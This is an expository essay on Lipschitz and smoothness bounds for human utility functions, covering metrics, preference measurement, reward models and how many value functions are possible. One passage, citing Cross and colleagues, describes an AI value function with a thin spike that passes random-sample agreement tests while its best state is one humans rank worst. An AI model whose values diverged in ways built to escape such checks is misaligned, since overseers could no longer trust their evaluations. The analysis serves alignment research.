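# Lipschitz and smoothness bounds on how much humans care about small changes in the world

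## What does it mean to say that human caring changes smoothly with the world?

A small change in the world usually matters less to people than a large one. A Lipschitz bound, named after the mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, makes this precise by requiring that the difference in value between two situations be at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. This limits how fast value can change as the world changes. The bound matters for the study of human values because nobody can ask people about every situation. Economists who infer preferences from choices and engineers who train AI systems on human judgments have to generalize from the few cases they have data on to many they don't.

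A council might describe a town by two numbers, the soot in its air (in micrograms per cubic metre) and the average wait at its hospital (in hours). To learn what a resident values, it might ask her to compare a few dozen imaginary versions of the town. Suppose she prefers 10 micrograms of soot to 20, and 20 to 30. She could still like 17 best without contradicting those answers. That would be odd, but to rule it out the council has to assume that her preferences among the levels it asked about are related to her preferences about the levels it didn't.

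In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) describe an experimenter, Alice, who watches a subject, Bob, choose between pairs of options. Alice has to restrict the preferences she will consider, because a Bob who was indifferent between all the options could have made any set of choices. They treat continuity, roughly the absence of sudden breaks, as the minimum needed to learn anything from finite data, but it isn't enough, as one of their examples shows when adapted to the town. Suppose the air is scored from 0 (foulest) to 1 (cleanest), and Bob always prefers cleaner air. A rival Bob has the same preferences above some low score 1/k, but below it he values the air more as it gets fouler, until he ranks the foulest air level with the cleanest. If Alice never asks about a score of exactly 0, some rival of this kind fits all her data. Asking more questions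 narrows the region where the rival can differ but never eliminates it.

### States, rankings and distances

A world state is a description of how things are, at one moment or over a whole history, to which a person can assign value. The pair (12, 3), for 12 micrograms of soot and a three-hour wait, is a simple example. Real world states contain far more detail. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) represents a world state as a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, which could in principle give the position of every atom in a bounded region.

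A preference order ranks world states as better, worse or equal. The resident need not have this ranking in mind, because preferences can be understood as dispositions. *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods*, a University of Chicago Law Review essay on measuring value for public policy, treats them this way, as what someone would favour if she attended to the comparison. The order is complete if it covers every pair of states, and partial if it leaves some pairs unranked. Partial orders are probably the normal case. For example, the resident may be unable to rank clean air with a five-hour wait against dirty air with a two-hour wait. *Lipschitz Bernoulli utility functions* (Ok and Weaver, 2021) gives two good reasons why this can happen. She may be using several criteria that conflict, or she may know too little about the options.

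A utility function assigns numbers to world states so that better states get higher numbers. Not every complete and consistent ranking has one. In a case adapted from *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods*, a resident always chooses the town with less soot, however slight the difference and however long the wait, and considers the wait only to break exact ties. If she had a utility function, then at each soot level there would be a gap between the number for a short wait and the number for a long one. Gaps at different soot levels could not overlap, and each would contain at least one fraction. But there are more possible soot levels than fractions, because the levels form a continuum while fractions can be listed one by one, so she has no utility function. A Lipschitz bound is a condition on utilities, so it cannot apply to her ranking. Incompleteness alone does not prevent the use of utilities.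 Ok and Weaver represent a partial order by a set of utility functions, where one option is at least as good as another when every function in the set gives it at least as high a number.

A metric is a rule that gives the distance d(x, y) between any two states, so it determines which changes count as small. For the town, suppose a microgram of soot and a quarter-hour of waiting each count as one unit, and the distance is the sum of the differences in soot and waiting. Then (12, 3) and (14, 3.5) are four units apart, two from soot and two from waiting. Facts about the town don't determine this exchange rate, so we have to choose it, and we also have to choose the scale of the utilities.

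AI developers run something like the council's survey on a huge scale. A reward model is a neural network trained on human comparisons to score an AI system's outputs. Developers usually start from a large language model and tune it on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other (*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, 2026). If an AI assistant drafted plans for the town and residents picked the better of two, a reward model trained on their choices would then score plans that no resident had seen. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each response in reward modelling typically appears in a single comparison, whereas a public ranking of 130 chatbots could draw on more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per chatbot. One comparison is too little to estimate a separate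 score for each response, so the network has to compute the score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. This relies on what the network learned at one point also holding nearby.

### From continuity to a speed limit

Continuity requires that the change in value can be made as small as one likes by making the change in the world small enough. It sets no rate. A Lipschitz bound does:

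|u(x) − u(y)| ≤ L·d(x, y) for all states x and y.

The smallest L for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which value changes anywhere. Differentiability is a separate condition that requires the utility function to look like a straight line (or a flat sheet) at every state when one zooms in far enough. Four one-line utility functions for the town, with s for soot and w for waiting hours, show how these conditions differ. Distance in each row is the absolute difference in s or w.

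| Utility | Continuous? | Lipschitz? | Differentiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −w², for waits up to 12 hours | yes | yes, L = 24 | yes |
| −max(0, s − 15): soot does no harm up to 15 | yes | yes, L = 1 | no, kink at 15 |
| −√s: the first trace of soot matters most | yes | no | no, vertical at 0 |
| 0 if w ≤ 4, otherwise −10 | no | no | no, break at 4 |

The square root is continuous, because the loss shrinks to zero as the pollution does, but it has no Lipschitz bound. Going from perfectly clean air to 0.01 micrograms lowers the value by 0.1 points, a rate of 10 per microgram. Going to only 0.0001 micrograms lowers it by 0.01 points, a rate of 100. The rate keeps growing as the amount shrinks, so no L is large enough. The four-hour cutoff isn't even continuous, since crossing it changes the value by a fixed amount, however small the change in the world. The function −w² satisfies a Lipschitz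 bound only because the table caps the wait. Without a cap, it keeps getting steeper as the wait grows.

Hölder smoothness, written β, puts these cases on one scale. For β up to 1, the condition is |u(x) − u(y)| ≤ C·d(x, y)^β for some constant C. The square root has β = ½, and β = 1 is the Lipschitz case. Above 1, only constant functions would satisfy this inequality, because if we cut the path between two states into n equal steps, the total change is at most n·C·(d/n)^β, which shrinks to zero as n grows. So for higher β the condition applies to the derivatives instead. At β = 1.5, for example, the slope must exist and satisfy the condition with exponent ½. Sun and colleagues assume that the true choice probabilities have some smoothness β as a function of the embedding. Their guarantee that a reward model will predict human choices accurately, given enough data, depends on this assumption.

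Knowing L lets a learner set limits on how much a person values outcomes she has not yet judged. Suppose the council knows that the resident gives the town 70 points at 10 micrograms and 40 points at 20, with the wait unchanged. If L is 5 points per microgram, her value at 15 micrograms must lie within 25 points of both figures, so between 45 and 65. If L is 3, it must be 55. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses this principle to construct upper and lower limits between the points an interviewer has already established. Other methods rely on much stronger assumptions. For example, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) assumes that utility is linear, a sum with fixed weights. Every comparison then narrows the possible weights, which also narrows the possible rankings of cases nobody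 has judged.

All of this depends on knowing L. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020), a paper on computing guarantees for automated decision-making, notes that a Lipschitz function with an unknown constant is, for computational purposes, mostly no better than a continuous one, since nobody can safely estimate how fast it changes. Claiming only that some L exists may not even rule anything out. If the hospital records waits in whole minutes, the four-hour cutoff satisfies a Lipschitz bound after all, with L = 10 points per minute, or 600 per hour.

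An upper bound also doesn't rule out indifference, because a constant utility satisfies it with L = 0. In an application to consumption over time, Chambers and colleagues therefore require an extra unit of consumption to add at most b, which is a Lipschitz bound, and at least a, which prevents utility from being constant. Fixing the scale helps too. If the best air must score 1 and the worst-ranked air 0, the rival Bob's value falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/k, so a bound of L eliminates every rival with k above L.

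Ok and Weaver show that L has a counterpart in a person's choices. They note that ordinary continuity of preference makes no reference to the metric, so it can never yield a rate, and they replace it with a condition on gambles. Suppose the resident prefers town x to town y by 2 points, and L is 0.5. Now suppose she chooses between two gambles instead. The first gives her x with probability 1 − λ and another town x′ with probability λ, and the second does the same with y and y′. If x′ and y′ are 12 units apart, the substitutes can favour the second gamble by at most 6λ points, while the original advantage of the first shrinks to 2(1 − λ). She therefore still prefers the first gamble whenever λ is below ¼. In general, the preference survives whenever λ is below K/(K + D), where D is the distance between the substitutes and K depends only on the original pair. Ok and Weaver prove that preferences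 obeying the usual independence rule for gambles meet this condition exactly when a set of Lipschitz utilities represents them.

### Three claims that sound alike

Talk of values "changing only a little" can mean any of these:

- One person's value differs little between nearby states: |u(x) − u(y)| ≤ L·d(x, y).
- Two people's utility functions u and v are close to each other: |u(x) − v(x)| ≤ ε at every state x.
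- The best state according to v is nearly the best according to u.

A Lipschitz bound on human caring is the claim about one person and two states, and it does not imply the other claims. Suppose a measures how clean the air is and b measures how fast the hospital is, and a fixed budget allows any mix with a + b = 1. One resident's utility is 2a + b and another's is a + 2b (the weights come from an example in Cross and colleagues). Both functions are linear, and therefore smooth, and both residents want more of both goods. Yet the second resident would spend the whole budget on the hospital, which the first resident considers the worst way to spend it.

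Closeness at every state, however, does protect the optimum. If u and v never differ by more than ε, then the value of u at v's best state is at most 2ε below u's maximum, because v can be at most ε too high at its own best state and at most ε too low at u's. The guarantee fails if u and v are close only at almost every state. Cross and colleagues consider an AI system whose value function, like the human one, is continuous and runs from 0 to 1. It passes a test if, on states drawn at random, it differs from the human function by more than a tolerance α with probability below β (here a probability, not a smoothness constant). They prove that, however strict the test, some value function passes it even though its single best state is one that humans rank worst. The construction adds a spike at the human minimum that is thin enough for random sampling to miss.

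A continuous function can have arbitrarily thin spikes, but a Lipschitz bound limits how thin a spike of a given height can be. If both functions obey the bound with constant L, their difference can change at a rate of at most 2L, so a disagreement of 1 at the spike's tip can only shrink gradually with distance. With L = 5 and a tolerance of α = 0.1, the disagreement stays above the tolerance for a distance of 0.09 in every available direction. In a world with one quantity, uniform sampling would hit that region at least 9% of the time, and a test with β = 0.09 would catch it. With ten quantities, and distance measured by the largest difference in any one of them, the region could fill as little as 0.09¹⁰ of the space, about 3 parts in 100 billion. Smooth caring therefore makes disagreement easier to detect, but this benefit shrinks rapidly as the description of the world includes more quantities.

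Cross and colleagues concede that their spiked functions are unnatural and that they have shown only that such functions exist, not that training is likely to produce them. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal account of the same work, says that closeness at every state would filter out the worst cases. But it describes a guarantee of this as doubtful in practice, because a change in a tiny region can break it.

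### How people value, and how they would on reflection

Whether a given L is right for human beings is partly an empirical question. Suppose the local newspaper prints the hospital's name in red whenever the average wait passes four hours, and residents' ratings of the town drop by ten points as the wait rises from 3 hours 59 minutes to 4 hours 1 minute. The drop reflects how they value the town, or at least how they answer surveys. It is hard to tell which, because behaviour alone does not reveal the preferences of an agent who may be irrational, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 (cited by Cross and colleagues).

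The question is also normative. On reflection, residents who noticed that the extra two minutes changed nobody's treatment might well give up those ten points and keep a gentle slope. But reflection need not remove every jump. *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods* describes Teddy, who spends his leisure on half-hour television shows. Two hours are better for him than an hour and a half, because they fit one more show, and anything in between is worth no more than an hour and a half. The essay finds nothing irrational in this jump. It does object to a jump in probabilities, where Teddy would prefer two hours to an hour and a half, but not if the two hours came with any risk, however tiny, of ending up with only one. The essay ascribes the axioms involved only to rational preferences, and behavioural economists have documented actual people violating all of them.

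A council that wants to serve its residents' considered values therefore can't simply read L off a survey. The answers may change more sharply than the values do if residents are reacting to a red headline, or less sharply if they don't realise that a few more minutes can make a patient too late for a stroke drug.

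## How are the size of a change and the strength of caring measured?

A Lipschitz constant is a ratio of value to distance, so it means nothing until both have units. If a resident loses 5 points for every extra microgram of soot, L is 5 per microgram or 5,000 per milligram, and the council's predictions are the same with either figure. But the council could create or destroy a Lipschitz bound by changing which towns count as close together or by attaching different numbers to the same ranking.

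### Distances that empty the bound of content

Suppose the council defines the distance between two towns as the difference in how much the resident values them, d(x, y) = |u(x) − u(y)|. The bound then holds with L = 1 for any utility function whatsoever. It holds for the resident with the four-hour cutoff, and it would hold for someone who loved waits of an even number of minutes and hated odd ones. All it tells us is that she cares about each change exactly as much as she cares about it. (Strictly, this d isn't a metric if she ranks two different towns equally, because it puts them zero apart. Adding any ordinary distance to it fixes that, and L = 1 still works.)

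A Lipschitz bound is just as uninformative at the opposite extreme, where every two different states are one unit apart (the discrete metric). Any utility with a limited range is then Lipschitz, with L equal to that range, and there are no small changes for the bound to restrict.

Another way to get a Lipschitz bound is to start from a sensible distance and change it. The utility −√s has no Lipschitz bound when distance is the difference in micrograms of soot, but it has one with L = 1 when the distance between soot levels s and t is √|s − t|. *Monotonic Extensions of Lipschitz Maps* (Ok, 2023) uses a general version of this method, which comes from the mathematician Gerald Beer. For each distance r, Ok finds the most that a function changes between points no more than r apart, draws a concave curve φ above those values, and replaces the original distance d with φ(d). The function then has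 L = 1. This is legitimate in a proof because Ok wants a conclusion about continuity and can carry it back to the original distance. As a claim about people it would be circular, because the new distance is built from the function whose steepness is in question.

So anyone who asserts a Lipschitz bound on caring has to choose the metric without consulting the values it will constrain. One way to check this is to test the metric on judgments that weren't used to choose it. Suppose the council bases its distance on Anna's values, and Anna doesn't care about trees. Then the distance between two towns that differ only in their trees is zero. If Ben cares about trees at all, his values violate the bound for every L, which shows the council that its distance reflects only what Anna cares about.

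### One near miss, four distances

A car is speeding down a straight road along a path two metres wide. A man could be standing a metre to the left of the path, in the middle of it, or a metre to the right of it. Suppose his survival is worth 100 points and his death 0. Here is how far apart these three possibilities are under four kinds of metric.

| Metric | Safe on the left and in the path | Safe on the left and safe on the right |
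|---|---|---|
| Physical: his position, in metres | 2 | 4 |
| Perceptual: differences visible from an airliner 10 km up | 0 | 0 |
| Feature-based: 100 if only one of the two has him hit, plus metres | 102 | 4 |
| Learned: distance between a network's embeddings | depends on training | depends on training |

Physical distance ranks the changes in the wrong order, because the two safe positions are the furthest apart but the difference between them matters least. It also requires a very large L. If ten centimetres at the edge of the path separate a near miss from a fatal impact, L is at least 1,000 points per metre. The same L has to apply to every state, so the bound allows that moving a park bench by ten centimetres could matter as much as a life. The bound is still true, but it is too loose to be useful for judging how much moving the bench matters.

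If a world state is a whole history, the one in which the car hits him includes an ambulance, a funeral and decades without him, so it is far from the one in which he survives. But the two histories in which he is safe also drift apart. Standing on the left instead of the right alters the air currents and the timing of everything he does next, and a purely physical distance counts every displaced molecule. Over a long enough history, nearly all pairs of states end up far apart, which is the same problem the discrete metric has.

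A perceptual metric counts the differences an observer can detect, so it depends on the observer. A witness on the pavement sees all three positions clearly. For a passenger in the airliner, two metres on the ground span about 0.7 arcminutes, slightly less than normal eyesight can resolve, so the difference is zero in the passenger's metric even though the man's life depends on it.

The feature-based metric gives the sensible answer, L = 1, because its designer gave being hit a weight of 100, which is also what survival is worth. With a weight of 1, L would be 100. Choosing the weight this way partly returns to measuring distance by |u(x) − u(y)|. Some evaluative input is probably unavoidable, since someone has to decide that collisions belong on the list of features and air currents don't. People with very different values could agree on the list even if they disagreed about the weights.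 In a learned metric, these decisions depend on how the network was trained, so an embedding, such as the ones reward models use, separates the safe man from the doomed one only if the network learned to do so in training.

### What a ranking can settle

Once the distance is fixed, the ratio still needs numbers for how strongly people care. Rankings are the easiest thing to get from people, so a natural question is how much of a utility function a ranking determines.

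In the 1950s the economist Gerard Debreu worked out which rankings have a continuous utility function. *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods* gives the version for bundles of goods. If the possible states form a connected region of ordinary n-dimensional space, a complete and transitive ranking of them has a continuous utility function exactly when the ranking is continuous. A ranking is continuous if, whenever x is better than y, every state close enough to x is better than y and every state close enough to y is worse than x.

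The core of the proof begins by supposing that the resident prefers x to y. By continuity, the set of states better than y and the set of states worse than x are both open, meaning that a small enough change to any state in either set leaves it in that set. Every state belongs to at least one of the sets, because a state no better than y must be worse than x. A connected region can't split into two separate open pieces, so the sets overlap, and the overlap contains states strictly between x and y. At least one of those has coordinates that are all fractions. Such states can be listed, so we can number them one by one, giving each new state a number midway between those of its neighbours in the ranking. Every other state gets the number that separates the listed states ranked below it from those ranked above it.

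The resident who always puts soot first, and considers the wait only to break exact ties, has preferences that fail Debreu's condition. She ranks (12, 3) above (12, 5), but any increase in soot in the first option, however small, reverses that ranking. For example, she ranks (12.001, 3) below (12, 5). No utility function, continuous or not, can represent her preferences, because it would need a separate interval of values for every soot level, and the number line doesn't have room for that many non-overlapping intervals.

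Strict priority alone doesn't cause this. The essay contrasts such a person with Henry, who always prefers more children and considers money only when the number of children is equal. The utility function c + f(y) represents his ranking, where c is the number of children and f rises with money y but stays between 0 and 1. If we take f(y) = y/(1 + y) and measure distance as the difference in children plus the difference in money, this utility satisfies a Lipschitz bound with L = 1. No amount of money makes up for having one child fewer, but Henry's utility is never steep, because no small change takes him from two children to one.

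Debreu's theorem guarantees a continuous utility function, but not a Lipschitz one. On the interval from 0 to 1, the functions x and √x rank every pair of points identically, but x has Lipschitz constant L = 1 and √x has none. The ranking doesn't determine the value of L either, since x/1,000 and 1,000x also represent it. When only one quantity varies and more of it is always better, the steepness of the utility function depends only on which numbers are chosen to represent the ranking.

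When there are two quantities, a ranking alone can rule out every Lipschitz utility. For example, a resident might have utility −w − √s, where w is hours of waiting and s is micrograms of soot, with distance measured as the difference in hours plus the difference in micrograms. Starting from clean air, she finds h² micrograms of soot exactly as bad as h extra hours of waiting, so any other utility v for the same ranking must fall equally for both. If v had Lipschitz constant L, the soot could lower it by at most L·h², and so could the extra wait. An hour's wait can be divided into n steps of 1/n hour, each lowering v by at most L/n², so the whole hour lowers v by at most L/n. Since this holds for every n, v doesn't fall at all over the hour, which contradicts her dislike of waiting.

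Ok and Weaver describe a condition, due to the mathematician Levin, that separates rankings with a Lipschitz utility from the rest. For every pair in which x is better than y, there must be some Lipschitz function that gives x a higher number than y and never gives a better state a lower number than a worse one. Levin proved that a complete ranking of a space that isn't too large meets this condition exactly when a single Lipschitz utility represents the whole ranking. Ok and Weaver object that the condition is about utility functions, which nobody observes, whereas choices are observable at least in principle. To prove that a continuous complete ranking of a compact space has a continuous utility, Ok gets around the restriction by merging tied states and using a new metric in which distances add up along the ranking. The utility is Lipschitz in that metric, but not necessarily in the original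 one.

A researcher who has learned a person's ranking perfectly may still know nothing about how steeply that person's values change. Similarly, *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) points out that an analyst running an experiment could have the right ranking at every stage and still report the utilities x, x/2, x/3 and so on. These converge to zero, which describes a person who is indifferent to everything. The paper shows that this kind of failure can happen even in theories where decision theorists regard the utility as unique.

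The philosopher Baccelli describes a common view that differences in utility are well defined only if they are derived from something like choice under risk or over time, or assumed from the start. Gambles, choice frequencies and limits on what people notice each provide a scale for measuring these differences, and the scales can be inconsistent with each other.

### Gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern measured strength of preference by choices between gambles. Their method assigns 1 to the best available town and 0 to the worst. If a resident is indifferent between a middling town for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling town gets 0.7. This works only if her ranking of gambles is complete and transitive and satisfies two further axioms. Independence requires that mixing the same third option into two gambles doesn't reverse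 her preference between them. The Archimedean axiom requires that if she prefers a to b and b to c, some mixture of a and c is better than b and another is worse.

Choices between gambles can distinguish a utility of x from √x. Someone with utility x is indifferent between 0.25 for certain and a 25% chance of 1 (with 0 otherwise), while someone with utility √x would need a 50% chance. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant and adding another constant leaves preferences over gambles unchanged, but no other change does. *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods* illustrates this with Fang, whose utilities for three bundles are 10, 20 and 30, so she is indifferent between the middle bundle and an even chance of the other two. Utilities of 100, 200 and 350 would keep her ranking, but she would then prefer the gamble, which would be worth 225. Utilities of 115, 215 and 315 preserve both her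 ranking and her indifference, but make L ten times larger. A figure for L therefore needs a reference range, such as the gap in utility between the best state and the worst.

Henry's case shows how much a plain ranking can leave out. Suppose he maximises the expected value of c + y/(1 + y), where c is the number of children and y is the amount of money. One child and nine units of money score 1.9. With no money, an 80% chance of two children and a 20% chance of one score 1.8. So Henry would give up an 80% chance of a second child for nine units of money, although no sum would make him give up a certain one. If he instead refused to trade any chance of a child for money, he would violate the Archimedean axiom, and this method could not assign him a utility.

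The condition on gambles that Ok and Weaver propose also ties strength of preference directly to distance, because only a large change in the world can outweigh a strong preference. The K in their condition is how far apart two substitutes must be before an even chance of swapping them in can offset a person's original preference. If the resident prefers one town to another by 2 points and L is 0.5, the substitutes must be at least 4 units apart.

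However, people's choices between gambles can reflect their attitudes to risk as well as how strongly they care. A resident who answers as if her utility were √x might care a great deal about the first improvements, or she might just dislike uncertainty. This matters especially for the Lipschitz bound, because economists often describe attitudes to risk with a utility function that has constant relative risk aversion, γ. For anyone even slightly averse to risk, the slope of this function is proportional to x^(−γ) and grows without limit as x approaches zero, so the function has no Lipschitz constant if it is taken literally down to zero.

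Chambers and colleagues show that an experimenter can recover this scale from finite data. When the options pay money and people prefer an option that pays more in every circumstance, an experiment that recovers their preferences over uncertain payoffs also recovers their utility, for most standard theories.

### Choice frequencies

People don't always choose the same way twice, and the Bradley–Terry model turns this inconsistency into a scale. Its assumption is that the log-odds of choosing x over y equal u(x) − u(y), or equivalently that

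P(x chosen over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

Two options with equal utility are equally likely to be chosen. An option whose utility is higher by 1 is chosen 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change these odds, but multiplying every utility by a constant does, so the unit is fixed. The model can be tested because it requires odds to multiply. If someone picks x over y three times out of four (odds of 3 to 1), and y over z equally often, the model predicts that they will pick x over z nine times out of ten (9 to 1).

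A Lipschitz bound on this scale limits how reliably people can choose between similar states. If L·d(x, y) is 0.1, people choose the better option at most 52.5% of the time. This maximum approaches 50% as the states get closer together.

Not everyone who models noisy choice makes this assumption. Chambers and colleagues allow very general errors, and assume only that people choose the better option with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin. If the odds never fall below 3 to 2, a resident picks the cleaner town at least 60% of the time, however slight the difference in soot. A Bradley–Terry model would then need a utility difference of at least 0.4 between every two towns. Since we can insert as many towns as we like between any two, the total difference would have to be infinite, so no Bradley–Terry utility could fit her choices.

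A more basic worry is that choice frequencies can reflect how easy a comparison is rather than how strongly someone cares. Someone offered $10.01 or $10.00 might take the extra cent 999 times out of 1,000, for log-odds of 6.9. The same person might choose a mountain holiday over another holiday three times out of four, for log-odds of 1.1. On this scale, the cent matters six times as much as the holiday. Pooling many people's answers adds a second problem, because 75% can mean that each person wavers or that a quarter of them firmly disagree with the rest. Both problems affect reward models trained on pooled comparisons.

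### Just noticeable differences

Since the nineteenth century, psychologists have used the just noticeable difference as a unit of measurement. It is the smallest increase that a person detects with some set probability, typically 75%. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) brought the idea into the theory of preference. When people can't detect small differences, they may be indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, but not between x and z. The standard theory rules this out by assuming that indifference is transitive. *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) retells Luce's example, in which nobody can taste the difference between a cup of coffee with n grains of sugar and one with n + 1. If indifference were transitive, nobody would care how much sugar was in the cup.

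Luce's alternative is a semiorder, in which a person prefers x to y only if the difference in utility exceeds a threshold. Dividing every utility by the threshold makes it 1:

x is preferred to y exactly when u(x) − u(y) > 1.

The resulting numbers carry information about strength, because any two utilities for the same semiorder must agree on how many thresholds separate two states. If going from y to x takes between four and five thresholds and going from z to y takes between one and two, then x is better than y by more than y is better than z, whichever utility one uses. Within a single threshold the utility is nearly arbitrary. Argenziano and Gilboa note that any strictly increasing function will do over the first threshold, provided that later ones repeat the pattern. That function could have infinite slope at a point, as the square root does at zero. So the scale can measure steepness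 over long distances, but it can't show whether the utility is Lipschitz over short ones.

A scale that treats all just noticeable changes as equal can also disagree with the gamble scale. Luce uses functions that give the just noticeable change at each level of utility, and on a scale fixed by gambles, that change need not be the same at every level. For example, a resident might notice an improvement in a good town only if it is a tenth of the full range, but notice one of a hundredth in a bad town.

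Argenziano and Gilboa propose comparing people's utilities in units of just noticeable differences, an idea the economist Francis Edgeworth put forward in 1881. A hundred dollars buys a rich person fewer noticeable improvements than it buys a poor one, and someone with a disability is likely to notice every extra hundred metres between the parking spot and the door. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that a simple consistency requirement leads society to add up people's utilities, each divided by the smallest utility difference that person notices. L then has the same unit for everyone, noticeable differences per unit of distance, which choices between gambles alone can't provide. A drawback is that people with keener senses get more weight. A wine taster who can tell apart five times as many vintages would count five times as much when the council chooses the wine. Argenziano and Gilboa grant that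 the method can look counterintuitive in some cases.

### From unnoticed changes to a bound

The limits of perception seem to support a bound on caring, and we can work out exactly which one. Suppose the resident never notices a change smaller than a distance δ. In terms of her semiorder, this means that |u(x) − u(y)| ≤ 1 whenever d(x, y) < δ. Suppose also that we can get from any state to any other along a path of possible states no longer than the distance between them. Towns described by soot and waiting time satisfy this, since we can change the soot gradually and then the wait.

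Now take any two states x and y, and cut the path between them into n equal steps. Each step is shorter than δ as long as n is greater than d(x, y)/δ, and the smallest whole number that satisfies this is at most d(x, y)/δ + 1. Each step changes her utility by at most 1, so

|u(x) − u(y)| ≤ d(x, y)/δ + 1.

For example, if a coffee drinker never notices a difference of less than half a gram of sugar, then cups with 0 and 4 grams differ by at most nine thresholds.

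The bound depends on the path assumption. If the possible states lie along a horseshoe, two of them can be close together across the gap but connected only by a long route, and the length of that route then has to replace d in the formula. If no path exists, as between Henry having one child and having two, the argument gives no bound.

The + 1 makes this weaker than a Lipschitz bound. A drinker who valued coffee by the number of complete half-grams of sugar in it would satisfy the inequality, even though her utility jumps at every half-gram. Over a distance D, the average slope can be as high as 1/δ + 1/D. This limit is 10% above 1/δ when D is ten times δ, but eleven times 1/δ when D is a tenth of δ, and it keeps growing as D shrinks. Ok calls a function "Lipschitz for large distances" if, for every minimum distance, some constant limits the slope between all points at least that far apart.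 Ok proves that, for uniformly continuous functions, this is equivalent to an inequality of the form a·d + b, here with a = 1/δ and b = 1.

That property alone is a weak requirement, because every bounded function has it. How much the inequality restricts a function depends on the size of δ. If the best and worst states differ in value by 30 thresholds, no two states can differ by more than that, so the inequality adds something only for states less than 29δ apart.

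The permitted jumps also depend on how small a preference the experimenter tries to detect. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% criterion for noticing a change corresponds to a utility difference of 1.1, and a 51% criterion to a difference of 0.04. A jump of 0.5, which would lead people to choose the better option 62% of the time, goes unnoticed by the first criterion but is obvious by the second. Experimenters can rule out ever smaller jumps, but the number of repetitions needed rises quickly, and reliably telling 51% from 50% takes about ten thousand.

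The weakest point is the reliance on what people notice, because people's failure to detect a change doesn't show that it is worthless to them. The forum discussion of *Quality Precision* (Ben, 2025) includes the claim that utility need not be noticed to be real and the complaint that nobody has an actual measure of utility. Argenziano and Gilboa imagine everyone giving one cent to a single person, who becomes rich while nobody else notices the loss. Their consistency requirement doesn't oblige society to approve the transfer, because it applies only when everyone else's situation stays exactly the same.

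People also learn about changes they can't sense directly. Carbon monoxide has no smell, so a perceptual metric can put a lethal room and a safe one at zero distance, but anyone who has read the alarm will value them very differently. If "noticing" includes reading the alarm, then the safe δ for carbon monoxide depends on both the gas and what the person knows about it, so tests of smell can't determine it.

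## How far does a Lipschitz bound shrink the set of possible values?

Before the council asks its resident anything, she could hold any of an enormous number of sets of values. No yes-or-no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of them, so bits are a convenient unit. With 2^k possibilities, or k bits, finding her values takes at least k yes-or-no questions in the worst case.

### Rankings with no smoothness at all

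There are six ways to rank three towns from best to worst, or 19 if some pairs may go unranked (Finch 2003, *Transitive Relations, Topologies and Partial Orders*). For 1,000 towns there are 1000! complete rankings without ties, so identifying one takes about 8,530 bits. Allowing ties adds only about 530 more. If the resident's ranking has no ties, each comparison gives the council at most one bit, and the council can learn the ranking in at most 8,977 comparisons, close to the minimum. It does this by inserting the towns into a list one by one, repeatedly comparing each new town with the middle town in the part of the list where it could still belong.

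Partial orders are far more numerous. Kleitman and Rothschild (1970) proved in *The number of finite topologies* that the number of topologies on n elements, measured in bits, grows as n²/4. On a finite set, a topology is equivalent to a preference order that may contain both ties and unranked pairs, so 1,000 towns give about 250,000 bits. Finch reports a sharper count of n²/4 + 3n/2, which adds 1,500 bits. Even if each comparison has three possible answers (better, worse or unranked), the council would have to ask about at least 158,000 of the 499,500 pairs.

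We can see where the n²/4 comes from by splitting the towns into an upper and a lower group of 500 each and leaving every pair within a group unranked. There are then 250,000 pairs with one town from each group. For each pair, the resident can rank the upper town above the lower one or leave the two unranked. Every pattern of choices is consistent, because transitivity only constrains chains of three or more towns and there are none here.

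Typical partial orders look much like this. In *Asymptotic enumeration of partial orders on a finite set* (1975), Kleitman and Rothschild show that nearly all large partial orders have just three layers, with about a quarter of the elements in the bottom layer, half in the middle and a quarter at the top. *Computer Simulations of Causal Sets* (2023), a physics paper that models spacetime as a partial order, cites a sampling experiment in which over 90% of the orders on 85 elements already had this form. A resident with such values could not rank any four towns so that each was better than the last. But anyone who prefers less soot can rank 1,000 towns that differ only in soot from worst to best. So most of the 250,000 bits describe values that nobody holds, and even weak assumptions about people rule those values out.

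Stronger assumptions can shrink the count dramatically. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, suppose that each option is a point in a d-dimensional space and that a person ranks the options by their distance from an ideal point. If the resident prefers one town to another, her ideal lies on the preferred town's side of the plane halfway between them. With 1,000 towns there are 499,500 such planes, and each cell that they cut out of the space corresponds to one ranking. In one dimension the planes are just midpoints on a line, so there are about half a million rankings, or 19 bits. In ten dimensions the number of rankings is roughly n^(2d)/(2^d·d!), which comes to 168 bits instead of 8,530. (Bits are only a minimum. Jamieson and Nowak show that in two dimensions, where the rankings amount to about 37 bits, some arrangements of the towns can still require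 999 questions.)

### Counting Lipschitz utilities

An ideal point is a strong assumption, because ten numbers then determine everything the resident thinks about towns. A Lipschitz bound limits only how steeply her utility can change. Infinitely many utility functions satisfy it, so we can count them only up to some error ε. The covering number of a class of functions is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in the class is within ε of at least one of them. For now, "within ε" means at every state. The base-2 logarithm of the covering number is the number of bits needed to specify a function in the class to within ε. This logarithm also appears in guarantees for AI systems trained on human preferences, such as the one proved in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025).

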